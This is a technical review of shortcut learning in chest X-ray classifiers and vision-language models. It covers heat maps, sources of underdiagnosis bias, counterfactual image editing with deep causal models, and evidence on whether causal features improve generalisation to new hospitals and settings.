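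A map of this kind describes one step in a calculation on one unaltered film. It doesn't show what the output *depends on*, because that means how the output would change if the film were different. Suppose a classifier returns "pneumonia" whenever it detects a metal token or a shadow in the lung. On a film that has both, removing either one has no effect, but removing both changes the output. Colouring both spots on the map doesn't show that either one alone is enough for the classifier to return "pneumonia".

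Real films contain a lot of this duplication. In Zech and colleagues' sample of NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important for predicting race, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

Sani and colleagues could not tell from maps of the lungs which of two overlapping features a classifier was using, and Sourget and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs of the eye. Heat maps also accompanied Hill and colleagues' knee networks, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls these maps spurious.

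Heat maps are more useful for deciding what to test. In the COVID-19 study, some highlighted text and the corners of films, and the researchers could then swap the text to see whether it mattered. Janizek also warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and its problems become clear only over many.

### One gap, three causes

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* investigated whether classifiers wrongly label patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. Gichoya and colleagues cite it as showing that Black and female patients would be missed more often. Such a gap can arise in several ways, so even measuring it well may not show what to fix.

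*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) considers what even a perfect learner would pick up from a biased dataset. It divides image features into those the disease produces and those that reveal the patient's group, such as age, sex or hospital. If the disease features contain all the image's information about the label, the group features are useless for prediction. They become useful when the group is connected with how common the disease is (a *prevalence disparity*), how it looks (a *presentation disparity*) or how people label it (an *annotation disparity*).

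For an invented example, suppose that a classifier flags 80 of every 100 films labelled "pneumonia" in one group of patients, and only 60 of every 100 in a second group. At least three different stories fit these numbers:

| What happened in the second group | What the 60 means | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few of its sick patients could get to the hospitals that supplied the training films, so the classifier learned to require stronger signs | The classifier misses cases it could have found | Collecting more films, or reweighting the ones there are |
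| Doctors order scans earlier in the illness, when shadows are fainter | Many films show too little to go on | Scanning both groups at the same stage |
| The program that turns reports into labels wrongly marked 25 of the 100 films as pneumonia | The classifier found 60 of 75 real cases, which is 80%, as in the first group | Relabelling the films |

The labels and outputs are the same in every row, so a hospital could not determine which remedy to choose by analyzing them alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that every method for removing bias relies on causal assumptions, whether or not its users state them.

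A common remedy is to train a network so that its features carry no information about the patient's group. This may help if a disease only seems rare in a group because its members had trouble getting to a clinic. But it can do harm when the difference in risk is real. Age affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a network that can't use age when it reads brain scans will make worse predictions. For unfair presentation disparities, Jones and colleagues doubt there is any general remedy except better data.

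Several of these mechanisms can operate together. In Zech and colleagues' study, most of the Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the films also counted one as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% reflects both its sicker patients and its looser labelling, in unknown proportions.

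Jones and colleagues use hypothetical examples and don't test the remedies. To decide whether a connection is unfair, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting and asking whether the connection would still exist. This makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to define an unbiased setting, which is most of the ethical question.

### When a shortcut is good evidence

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the chest drain a non-causal feature, but nothing else in the X-ray causes the lung to collapse either. The drain marks patients whose doctors already know about the collapse, so it's useless for finding untreated patients in an emergency department. But if a researcher is searching an archive for everyone who has had a collapsed lung, a drain is excellent evidence.

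Testing at other hospitals may not expose a classifier's reliance on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, defines them as signals that are non-causal, irrelevant to the task and unstable when the setting changes. The drain can be stable across settings, and so fail the last condition, yet still make a classifier dangerous. Zech and colleagues anticipated this, writing that models exploiting common medical practice might generalise well and still have little clinical value.

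Age is a harder case. DeGrave gave the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. He said this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that doctors would expect a COVID-19 finding to be based on signs of disease in the image, so they might misinterpret it.

The type of scanner raises the same difficulty, and the invented hospital from the start shows how large the error can be. A classifier that has learned only to spot portable scanners raises its estimate of pneumonia from the average of 14% to 36% when it detects one. A doctor who knows that the patient is in intensive care already puts the chance at 50%. Her estimate is correct, and the type of scanner should not change it, because within each ward pneumonia is equally common among patients scanned on either machine. But if she treats the classifier's higher estimate as new evidence from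 the lungs, she will multiply her odds by about 3.5 and arrive at 78%.

Using the scanner as a cue would improve how a program sorts a queue of X-rays when it has no other information. But if the program gives a second opinion to a doctor who has the patient's notes, the same fact is counted twice, once from the notes and once through the program's use of the scanner. The claim that the scanner is a shortcut applies to this second use.

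### Shortcuts in current models

The classifiers in the studies above date from about 2017 to 2024, and most only assigned labels. Many newer systems are *vision-language models*, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They still rely on the old shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites a gap like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in several models trained to match images to text, and notes that these models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated.

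*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) asked a model to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts that ranked highest was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor already suspected the patient was ill. (Whether a chest with a pacemaker in it counts as normal is perhaps also a matter of definition.)

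Vision-language models can also ignore the image and answer from the question alone, a shortcut that older classifiers couldn't take. For comparison, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) therefore includes models that get only the question. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model "visually reliant" if its prediction changes when researchers remove the image or make it uninformative. It compares the model's answers with the real image to its answers with a blank image, an image with its pixels shuffled, a deliberately confusing substitute, and no image.

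*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied tests of this kind to models trained to write out their reasoning. On four benchmarks, a model trained with images used the language of visual findings in 64% to 83% of its responses. In roughly 50% to 70% of those responses, altering the image did not change the final answer. In one case, a model trained only on text gave the same answer and equally detailed visual reasoning for a correct image and a shuffled one.

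An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the real image had no influence. On a yes-or-no question, a model that used the real image may give the same answer for a blank one by chance. Over many questions, though, these rates make the written reasoning poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

Average scores can still hide such failures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that performance could collapse for particular findings. It gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels so that differences in illness would not look like bias. Because labels extracted from reports can be wrong, it also repeated its main result on films in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

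Blanking an X-ray tests whether a model uses the image at all. A model that only detects chest drains would pass, because blanking the image also removes the drain and would change the model's answers. Testing whether the model uses the lung's appearance requires altering the lung in the image while leaving the drain in place.

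## Editing an X-ray to ask what would have changed

Suppose an X-ray shows a *pleural effusion* (fluid around the lung) and a chest drain, and someone edits the image to remove the fluid. Whether they should also remove the drain depends on the purpose of the edit. If the edit is meant to test whether a classifier responds to the fluid, the drain has to stay, because removing both would make it unclear which change affected the output. If it is meant to show what this patient's X-ray would have looked like without an effusion, the drain should probably go, because doctors would have had no reason to insert it.

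Researchers call both kinds of picture *counterfactual images*, although only the one without the drain answers a question about the patient.

### Infer the noise, change an attribute, redraw the film

Computing the film works like answering the earlier question about the patient and the portable scanner: keep her noise the same and change a rule. For an X-ray, the noise is everything about the picture that the named attributes leave open, such as the patient's build, her posture and the grain of the film. Nobody can write down the rule that turns all this into pixels. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, therefore trained neural networks to stand in for the rules. A *deep structural causal model* of this kind computes a counterfactual in three steps:

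1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise that fits this film and its attributes.
2. **Action.** Replace the rule for one attribute, for example by setting "effusion" to "absent".
3. **Prediction.** Run the rules again with the same noise.

In the version for images, one network (the encoder) compresses the film x into a short code z, which covers large-scale features such as the shape of the chest. Another network (the decoder) takes the code and the attributes a and produces a predicted film, μ(z, a), which is often blurry. Whatever the prediction misses counts as pixel-level noise. In the simplest case, the edited film with new attributes a′ is

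x′ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Suppose a pixel at the base of the lung has a brightness of 200, and the decoder predicts 190 with an effusion and 90 without one. The edited pixel is 90 + (200 − 190) = 100. Adding the 10-unit difference between the actual and predicted brightness to the new prediction preserves fine detail that the decoder doesn't reproduce.

Pawlowski and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and brain scans. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, extended it to chest X-rays with a more powerful decoder, which they trained on X-rays from 62,336 patients. Their model's five variables are age, sex, race, disease (effusion) and the image. They assumed that age influences disease, so showing the same patient at 80 takes two calculations. The model first uses the noise inferred for her to calculate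 whether she would have an effusion at that age, and then generates the matching X-ray. Removing the effusion does not change her age, because the model has no arrow from disease to age.

### What should change along with the fluid

A large effusion squeezes the lung, so the lung should be bigger in the edited film, where the effusion is gone. The fluid can also hide the edge of the heart, and the decoder can then only fill in that edge based on other patients' films. If heart failure caused the effusion, the heart was probably enlarged before the fluid arrived, and it should stay enlarged in the edited film.

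Whether the drain would be there depends on the imagined history. If the fluid had never formed, there would be no drain, but if doctors had just finished removing the fluid, the drain would still be in place. "No effusion" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "medium total cholesterol" in Spirtes and Scheines's example.

The causal graph doesn't settle this, because lung volume, heart size and drains aren't variables in it. Training sorts everything the graph leaves out into effects of the disease, which the edit changes, and noise, which it keeps. Drains are more common in patients with effusions, so the decoder may learn to draw a trace of one whenever the disease is present, and the edit would then remove that trace. If the code z encodes the drain instead, the edit would keep it.

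The result depends on which variables and films the designers choose. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues included only patients who had an effusion or no findings, so "no effusion" in their model means something close to "healthy". For the patient with heart failure, the correct edited film would show an enlarged heart and no fluid, but their selection rule excludes such films from the training set. They stress that any conclusion from the method depends on whether the assumed causal model is correct.

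### Three checks on an edited film

Nobody has a film of the same patient at the same moment without her effusion, so researchers can't compare the edited film with the truth. They check instead for properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned these properties into measurements. If F(x, a, a′) is the film that results from changing the attributes of x from a to a′, the checks are:

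| Check | Procedure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Request the attributes the film already has | F(x, a, a) = x |
| Reversibility | Change an attribute, then change it back | F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x |
| Effectiveness | Change an attribute, then have a separate program read it from the edited film | The program returns a′ |

To test composition and reversibility, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures the average pixel difference from the original. Repeating an edit many times makes small errors easier to see. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter tests, such as whether changing two attributes one after the other gives the same X-ray as changing both at once.

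A program that always returns the original X-ray is useless, but it gets perfect scores on the composition and reversibility checks, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Composition also doesn't suit every method. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves it out, calling it ill-defined for image generators that use *guidance*, a technique that pushes a picture towards the requested attribute. Such a generator would presumably exaggerate an effusion even if someone asked it to change nothing.

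Measured effectiveness depends on the program that reads the attribute. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that their models could ignore a requested change, so they fine-tuned the decoder until a set of attribute predictors output the requested values, then used the same predictors to grade the results. After random changes to the disease, the effusion predictor recovered the requested status with an AUC of 0.982, up from 0.724 before fine-tuning and higher than its AUC of 0.942 on real films.

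If edited films are easier to classify than real ones, the edits may exaggerate the signs of an effusion or add whatever patterns this predictor responds to. For example, if the predictor had learned to use chest drains as a sign of effusion, a model that draws drains would score highly.

Even perfect scores on all three checks would show only that the edits behave like those of *some* causal model. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) uses portraits to show how wrong such a model can be. Suppose half of all people smile in their portraits, whatever their age. In one model, making a person older doesn't change their expression. In another, it turns every smile into a neutral face and every neutral face into a smile. Both models generate the same portraits with the same labels and have the same causal graph.

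The smile-flipping model also passes the checks. If nobody changes the age, the face stays the same. Making someone older and then younger flips the smile twice, which restores it. And the person ends up the requested age.

### What images and labels leave open

Pan and Bareinboim used the causal hierarchy theorem to prove that images and their labels almost never determine the right counterfactual edit. They also proved that adding the correct causal graph is still not enough.

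The difficulty, once again, is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. In their main example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. If we edit a portrait of a young man without grey hair to make him old, how likely is he to have it? At least three models fit the data:

| Model | Chance of grey hair |
|---|---|
| Separate, independent noise determines hair colour at each age | 40% |
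| Anyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old | 25% |
| Age has no effect on hair, and a hidden common cause makes them correlate | 0% |

Out of 100 people, 20 are grey when young and 40 must be grey when old, so ageing has to turn 20 of the other 80 grey, which gives the 25%.

A graph with an arrow from age to hair and no hidden common cause rules out 0%. The remaining models give answers between 25% and 50%. The answer is 50% if all 40 people who are grey when old come from the 80 who aren't grey when young, which is biologically odd but consistent with the data.

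The same arithmetic applies to the drain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of patients with an effusion have a drain, that 5% of patients without one do, and that there are no confounders. For a patient with both an effusion and a drain, the probability that they would still have had the drain without the effusion is between 0 and 5/30 (about 17%). If we also assume that an effusion never stops doctors from inserting a drain, the probability is exactly 5/30. An editor that always keeps the drain is therefore wrong about most of these patients, although it is what someone testing a classifier needs.

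Pan and Bareinboim get partial answers by relaxing the goal in two ways. First, the user lists the features that matter, called the *care set*, and everything else may change freely. Second, the edit doesn't have to match the true probabilities for those features, as long as it stays within the range that the data and the graph allow. They proved that any model that fits the data exactly and respects the graph meets this standard.

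Pan and Bareinboim tested the idea on coloured digits, where they knew the true rules. Large digits were usually red because a hidden factor affected both digit and colour. They were also less likely to have a blue bar above them, because the digit itself affected the bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore leave the colour the same and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Pan and Bareinboim's method stayed within the permitted range in all four runs. A standard generator often changed the colour and hardly ever removed the bar. A method designed to change one feature at a time correctly kept the colour but wrongly kept the bar.

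The guarantee covers only labelled features that can in principle be read from the image without error. A chest drain may qualify, but a disease often won't. Early pneumonia, for example, sometimes leaves no visible shadow.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing guarantees matter. Pan and Bareinboim object to producing counterfactual images without checking whether the data determine them. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prefer to measure how well their model does on the three checks, and not be bound by the lack of a theoretical guarantee. They assume there are no unobserved confounders, but that assumption doesn't settle what would have happened to one patient. They also acknowledge that several codes z can fit the same film equally well. Making the code depend on the attributes can reduce this ambiguity. They built a version of the model that does this, but didn't use it for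 the X-rays.

Later research still relies on assumptions. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews what deep structural causal models can answer when the causal structure is already known, and still finds open questions. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* uses the same three checks when the true counterfactual isn't available.

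### Editing a film to probe a classifier

Much of this difficulty disappears when the question is about a classifier's output rather than the patient. A researcher can run the classifier on the edited film and read the result without knowing what the patient would have looked like. It may still be unclear which change in the film affected the output, and whether the classifier responds to the same thing in ordinary films.

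Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to making such edits with a generative model, because this explains one black box with another. If the output changes, the reason may lie in the generator's habits. They construct edits from the classifier's own responses instead:

1. Take images that the classifier labels as diseased, and cover parts of each one to find a small set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce that label. In the most successful variant, covering those pixels also has to remove the label.
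2. Given an image that the classifier labels as healthy, find the most similar diseased image.
3. Shift a small patch of the healthy image, step by step, towards the brightness values of the diseased image's important pixels. If the label doesn't change, try a bigger patch.

The method was tested on brain scans and photographs of skin, but not on chest X-rays. It changed the classifier's label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images while staying within a set distance of the original. Two methods based on generators altered the images far more. One of them turned different scans into near copies of each other, so it had apparently learned only one way to change the label.

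The comparison somewhat favours Kelly and colleagues' method, which searches for small changes and is scored on keeping them small. When Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes to the skin images, the generators succeeded more often.

A changed label shows that the classifier responds to the patch, but not what the patch represents. Kelly and colleagues don't require the patch to look like disease. They argue that an auditor should know if a medically meaningless change makes a classifier report a tumour. This is reasonable, but a search for such changes can also find weaknesses that would never matter on a real scan.

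Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one property in a series of small steps and record the classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average steepness of the resulting curve, ignoring its direction:

score = (1/n) · Σ |slope of the output at step i|

A series of edited images can reveal effects that a before-and-after comparison would miss. For example, an age classifier might rate a young person as older while her brown hair turns grey, then as younger again once it's a fashionable white. Penzel and Denzler check that the output follows the property and isn't just fluctuating by comparing the score with those from 10,000 random reshufflings of the same data.

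In one experiment, three networks learned to tell cats from dogs. One trained on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When an image editor gradually darkened a dog's fur, both networks with biased training changed their answer at some point, while the network trained on ordinary photographs kept classifying the animal as a dog.

The scores separate the networks less clearly. The biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, and the ordinary one scored 0.0099. By this measure, the ordinary network was almost as sensitive to fur colour, even though its answer never changed. Darkening the background gave much lower scores, down to 0.00006, but all were statistically significant. A significant result in this test can evidently be far too small to matter, and the curves are more informative than the score.

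### When an edit changes too much

A generator learns which features usually occur together, and its edits can reproduce those correlations. Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*. They further trained Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose program that makes images from text, on about 170,000 chest X-rays with short descriptions. The program edits an X-ray without a causal graph, using a changed description, for instance "no cardiomegaly" instead of "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

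On the usual measures, its disease edits were better than those of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' model. The average pixel difference from the original was 14.2, compared with 16.7, and the edits moved a disease classifier's output by 0.89 on average, compared with 0.81. But in the example films, removing the heart enlargement also removed the patient's pacemaker. The other medical devices stayed, even though the training descriptions used only the general term "support devices" for all devices, including pacemakers.

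Kumar and colleagues explain that patients with enlarged hearts often get pacemakers, and that pacemakers can contribute to the enlargement. But people also need pacemakers for conditions that don't show on an X-ray, so editing the heart to a normal size shouldn't automatically remove the pacemaker. Though the edit is useful for learning about the dataset, it would fail as a test of a classifier, because either the heart or the pacemaker could account for a change in the output. It could still get a high effectiveness score, because removing a pacemaker would count as a success if the disease classifier relied on pacemakers.

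Edits made by models with a causal graph may have side effects too. After De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues randomly changed the patient's race, their effusion predictor had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.942 on real films. Their graph has no arrow from race to disease, so the change should have left the signs of an effusion intact. Redrawing the film probably doesn't explain the lower AUC, because the AUC was 0.969 after changes to the patient's sex.

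One remedy is to paste in something real instead of using the generator, much as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the text between films. Penzel and Denzler did this for skin cancer classifiers. Some were trained on data in which half of the harmless moles had a colourful patch beside them, and others on images without patches. They blended patches into ten images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, using five different patches for each image. For one type of network, the score was 0.0053 after training with patches and 0.0006 after training without them. On average, the network trained with patches changed its answer from "melanoma" to "healthy".

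This is better evidence than the fur experiment. A pasted patch can leave unnatural edges or cover part of the mole, but both networks received the same edited images, so the difference in their responses must come from their training.

Pasting can't add or remove an effusion convincingly, so some tests will still need a generator. Penzel and Denzler recommend looking at the edited films, which helps, although a radiologist may not notice every change that affects a classifier. Another precaution is to run the film through the generator without changing any attribute, and to compare the classifier's results on this unedited output and on the edited film. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the visible effects of their edits in this way. Their model works at only 192 by 192 pixels, which could easily blur a thin wire or tube, and a comparison with the original film would mix the effects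 of the blurring and the edit.

Edits can also test other explanations. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and Sinha (2026) tested whether heat maps and similar methods find the part of a chest X-ray that a vision-language model used. Normally nobody knows which part the model used, so they started with questions for which an expert had marked the relevant region, and kept only those where editing confirmed that the region was responsible for the model's answer. They tried 11 methods on six models, both when the models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first. The existing methods often failed to find the evidence, but the researchers' new method did substantially better.

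This is a fairer test than asking a doctor whether a heat map looks sensible. But it includes only cases in which the model used the region that the expert had marked, so it doesn't show how well the methods would expose a model that relied on a drain or a scanner label elsewhere in the film.

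## Whether predictors built on causes hold up better in new settings

Developers seldom edit X-ray films to find out what a classifier responds to. More often they test it somewhere new, such as another hospital. Accuracy that holds up there does not prove that the classifier has learned causes. A well-known theoretical argument supports only the converse, that a predictor that uses only the causes of its target will keep working when the setting changes. The argument is valid but requires strong assumptions, and on 16 real tasks, predictors that used all the available features did at least as well as those that used only causes.

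### The argument from invariance

Suppose the target Y follows a rule that computes it from its direct causes, C, and some noise. The *invariance condition* says that for any two settings e and e′ and any values c of the causes,

P_e(Y | C = c) = P_e′(Y | C = c)

Two assumptions guarantee this. First, nobody intervenes on Y itself, so the rule that determines Y and the noise in it are the same everywhere. The other variables may change in any way. Second, the predictor has access to every direct cause of Y, apart from noise that is independent of the rest. A hidden confounder violates the second assumption.

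In the invented hospital, the ward is the only recorded cause of pneumonia, and the pneumonia rate is 50% in intensive care and 5% among outpatients. Both rates stay the same in the second hospital, which has 300 intensive-care patients instead of 200, but the rate among portable films rises from 36% to 41%. A flu epidemic that doubled the outpatient rate would break the invariance, because it would change the rule for the disease.

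Under invariance, the error for each combination of causes is the same in every setting. The overall error is also the same if the noise has the same spread in every case, but otherwise it can change with the mix of patients. For example, a program that knows only the ward can do no better than answer "no pneumonia" for everyone, which is wrong for 14% of patients in the first hospital and 18.5% in the second.

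Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which the errors can be calculated exactly. Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1, so X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄ are three separate estimates of Y, each with an expected squared error of 1. A predictor trained on all the features averages the three, which cuts the error to 1/3. Now suppose that in a new setting X₃ comes out too high by t. The average is then too high by t/3, and the error becomes 1/3 + t²/9. (The causes shift too in this example, but that makes no difference to the predictors below.)

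| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and X₄ | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.44 |

The causes-only predictor is guaranteed only to have the smallest worst-case error when any feature could shift by any amount. For shifts smaller than √6, about 2.4 times the spread of the noise, it does worse than the predictor that uses every feature. Someone who knows that X₄ won't shift can halve the causes-only error by adding an effect of the target as an input.

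### Invariant risk minimization

Usually nobody has a list of the causes, and the pixels of an image don't come sorted into causes and effects. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find stable features automatically, using training data from several known settings. It splits the predictor into a part φ that turns the input into features and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the error in setting e, the aim is to

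minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), subject to w being the best possible final part for φ in every setting at once.

Suppose the training data come from the two invented hospitals. If φ extracts the scanner type, the best w predicts 36% and 6% in the first hospital but 41% and 7% in the second. No single w is best in both, so the constraint rules out this φ. If φ extracts the ward, the same w, which predicts 50% and 5%, is best in both. In practice, a penalty replaces the strict constraint.

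IRM can only reject features whose relationship with the label varies *among the training settings*. If both hospitals had the same mix of patients and used their scanners in the same way, IRM would not reject the scanner as a feature. In Kostin and colleagues' example, the two training settings differ only in X₁, so IRM uses all four features and has no protection against a shift in X₃.

An older method, *invariant causal prediction*, looks for every set of features that passes a stability test and keeps only the features that all these sets share. Here it keeps only X₁. X₁ is a genuine cause, but if a predictor uses it without X₂, the predictor's error grows without limit as X₂ shifts.

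### When every input is an effect

The argument doesn't apply to a classifier that detects a disease from an X-ray alone. Nothing in the X-ray causes the disease, so a predictor restricted to causes would have to give every patient the same 14% probability of disease.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a disease Y affects a measurement X, such as a heart trace, and a patient characteristic V, such as age or body mass index, affects both. If only the distribution of V changes, P(Y | X) generally changes too, but P(Y | X, V) doesn't. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X, V) depends only on how common the disease is at each value of V and on how the disease and V produce the measurement, neither of which has changed.

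For instance, let V be the ward, and suppose, as before, that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have a visible opacity. Among patients with an opacity, 57% have pneumonia in the first hospital and 64% in the second, so a classifier trained on the film alone at the first hospital will be miscalibrated at the second. But among intensive care patients with an opacity, 89% have pneumonia in both hospitals, and among outpatients with an opacity, 30% do in both.

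The stable predictor combines an effect of the disease, X, with one of its causes, V. In one simulation, Blaas and colleagues found that a predictor using X alone did worse than chance after a large change in the patient mix, while one using both X and V still performed as well as possible. In another simulation, the two performed almost equally well. They warn that adding V can make a predictor less robust if V correlates with the disease only through a confounder and that correlation changes. Deciding whether to add V therefore requires knowing which situation applies.

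### Sixteen tasks with real changes of setting

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the practical advice on 16 tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables of facts about people or institutions, and each task holds back at least one setting, such as a region or a group of schools, for testing. Using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner, they formed three nested sets of features:

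- **Causal.** The feature almost certainly affects the target, and it's hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal.** This set adds features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **All.** Everything in the table.

One task is to predict whether a person's income is high or low, with New England held back for testing. Of the 23 features, 4 are causal (age, gender, race and place of birth). The arguably causal set of 15 adds features such as education, occupation and working hours, which affect income but may also depend on it. The other 8 include marital status and several kinds of health insurance.

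Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, predictors using all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training settings. In 7 tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

The causal features didn't even reduce the *drop* in accuracy between settings. The drop was significantly smaller with all the features in 7 tasks. Causal features had a clear advantage on this measure in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the model got it by giving the same answer for every patient. (A program that always gives the same answer is extremely robust in some respects.)

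On the eight tasks with enough training settings to test them, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and four related special-purpose methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

The size of the differences is clearer in Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, who reused these three feature sets in work that they later presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. Their average accuracies were:

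| Method and place of testing | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, training settings | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost, new settings | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, new settings | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM, new settings | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best method overall. Nearly all of its improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining features added only 0.3 percentage points in new settings. The neural network did slightly better without them. These results are averages over five random configurations for each method, so careful tuning might change the small differences. The evidence against using only a short list of features that are certainly causes is still much stronger than the evidence for including every feature.

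### Why the causal features did worse

Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold in data like these, though they don't dispute the theorem itself. Their own causal sets make the second assumption unlikely, because age, gender, race and birthplace leave out many of the direct causes of income.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relationship with the target varied between settings. Many of the features labelled causal were among the least stable, such as race and place of birth in the income task. Many of the non-causal features had relationships with the target that hardly varied, so it's unsurprising that a model with access to them did well.

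These plots score features one at a time, but the invariance condition applies to all the direct causes together. A cause can look unstable by itself because another cause has changed, as X₁ does when X₂ shifts. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features were misclassified or that there were unmeasured confounders. Either explanation is plausible, but if instability is always treated as proof of a mistake about the causes, no dataset could count against the claim that causes are stable. This is the kind of circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues described.

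A third possibility is that the same cause has different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which y = ax + s(b · r) + noise, where they call x the causal feature and r a set of non-causal features. They trained the predictors on data with s = 1. The predictor using all the features was more accurate when s stayed at 1 in the test data, but the predictor using only x was more accurate when s changed to −1. However, if we read the equation as a structural causal model, r is also a cause of y, and changing s changes the rule that generates y. The simulation therefore supports dropping features whose relationship with the target will reverse, whether or not they are causes.

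Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders. A state's economic policy, for example, may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. If policies differ between states and nobody records them, the relationship between income and food stamps will also differ between states. Extra features can then improve predictions by standing in for the unrecorded policy, even if they have no effect on the target.

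To test this, they looked at what happened when a model moved from a smaller feature set to a larger one. Their *sign consistency* score is the share of comparisons in which a quantity moved in the helpful direction when accuracy improved. Two quantities matter most:

- **Conditional informativeness** is how much the features reveal about the label within a setting. It should rise.
- **Concept shift** is how much the relationship between features and label depends on the setting. It should fall.

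For XGBoost, Reddy and colleagues report a score of 0.89 for both. So when extra features improved accuracy, they usually made the relationship both more stable and more informative. This fits poorly with the common view that non-causal features improve accuracy but reduce stability.

The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is less direct. Reddy and colleagues infer them because several kinds of shift occur together in the data, and they asked GPT-4o to suggest what the confounders might be. But states also have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the rule for Y itself changes between states. This violates the first assumption and could produce similar shifts.

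### Worst cases and typical cases

These results don't contradict the theorem, because a worst-case guarantee implies little about average performance over the shifts that actually occur. For example, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) includes a theorem that a model using only causal variables is optimal in the worst case, but reports that a version using all the variables performed better.

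Which measure of performance matters depends on the decision. A hospital buying a classifier for its own patients mainly needs to know how well it will work on them. A regulator approving it for a thousand hospitals may reasonably care more about the hospital where it performs worst.

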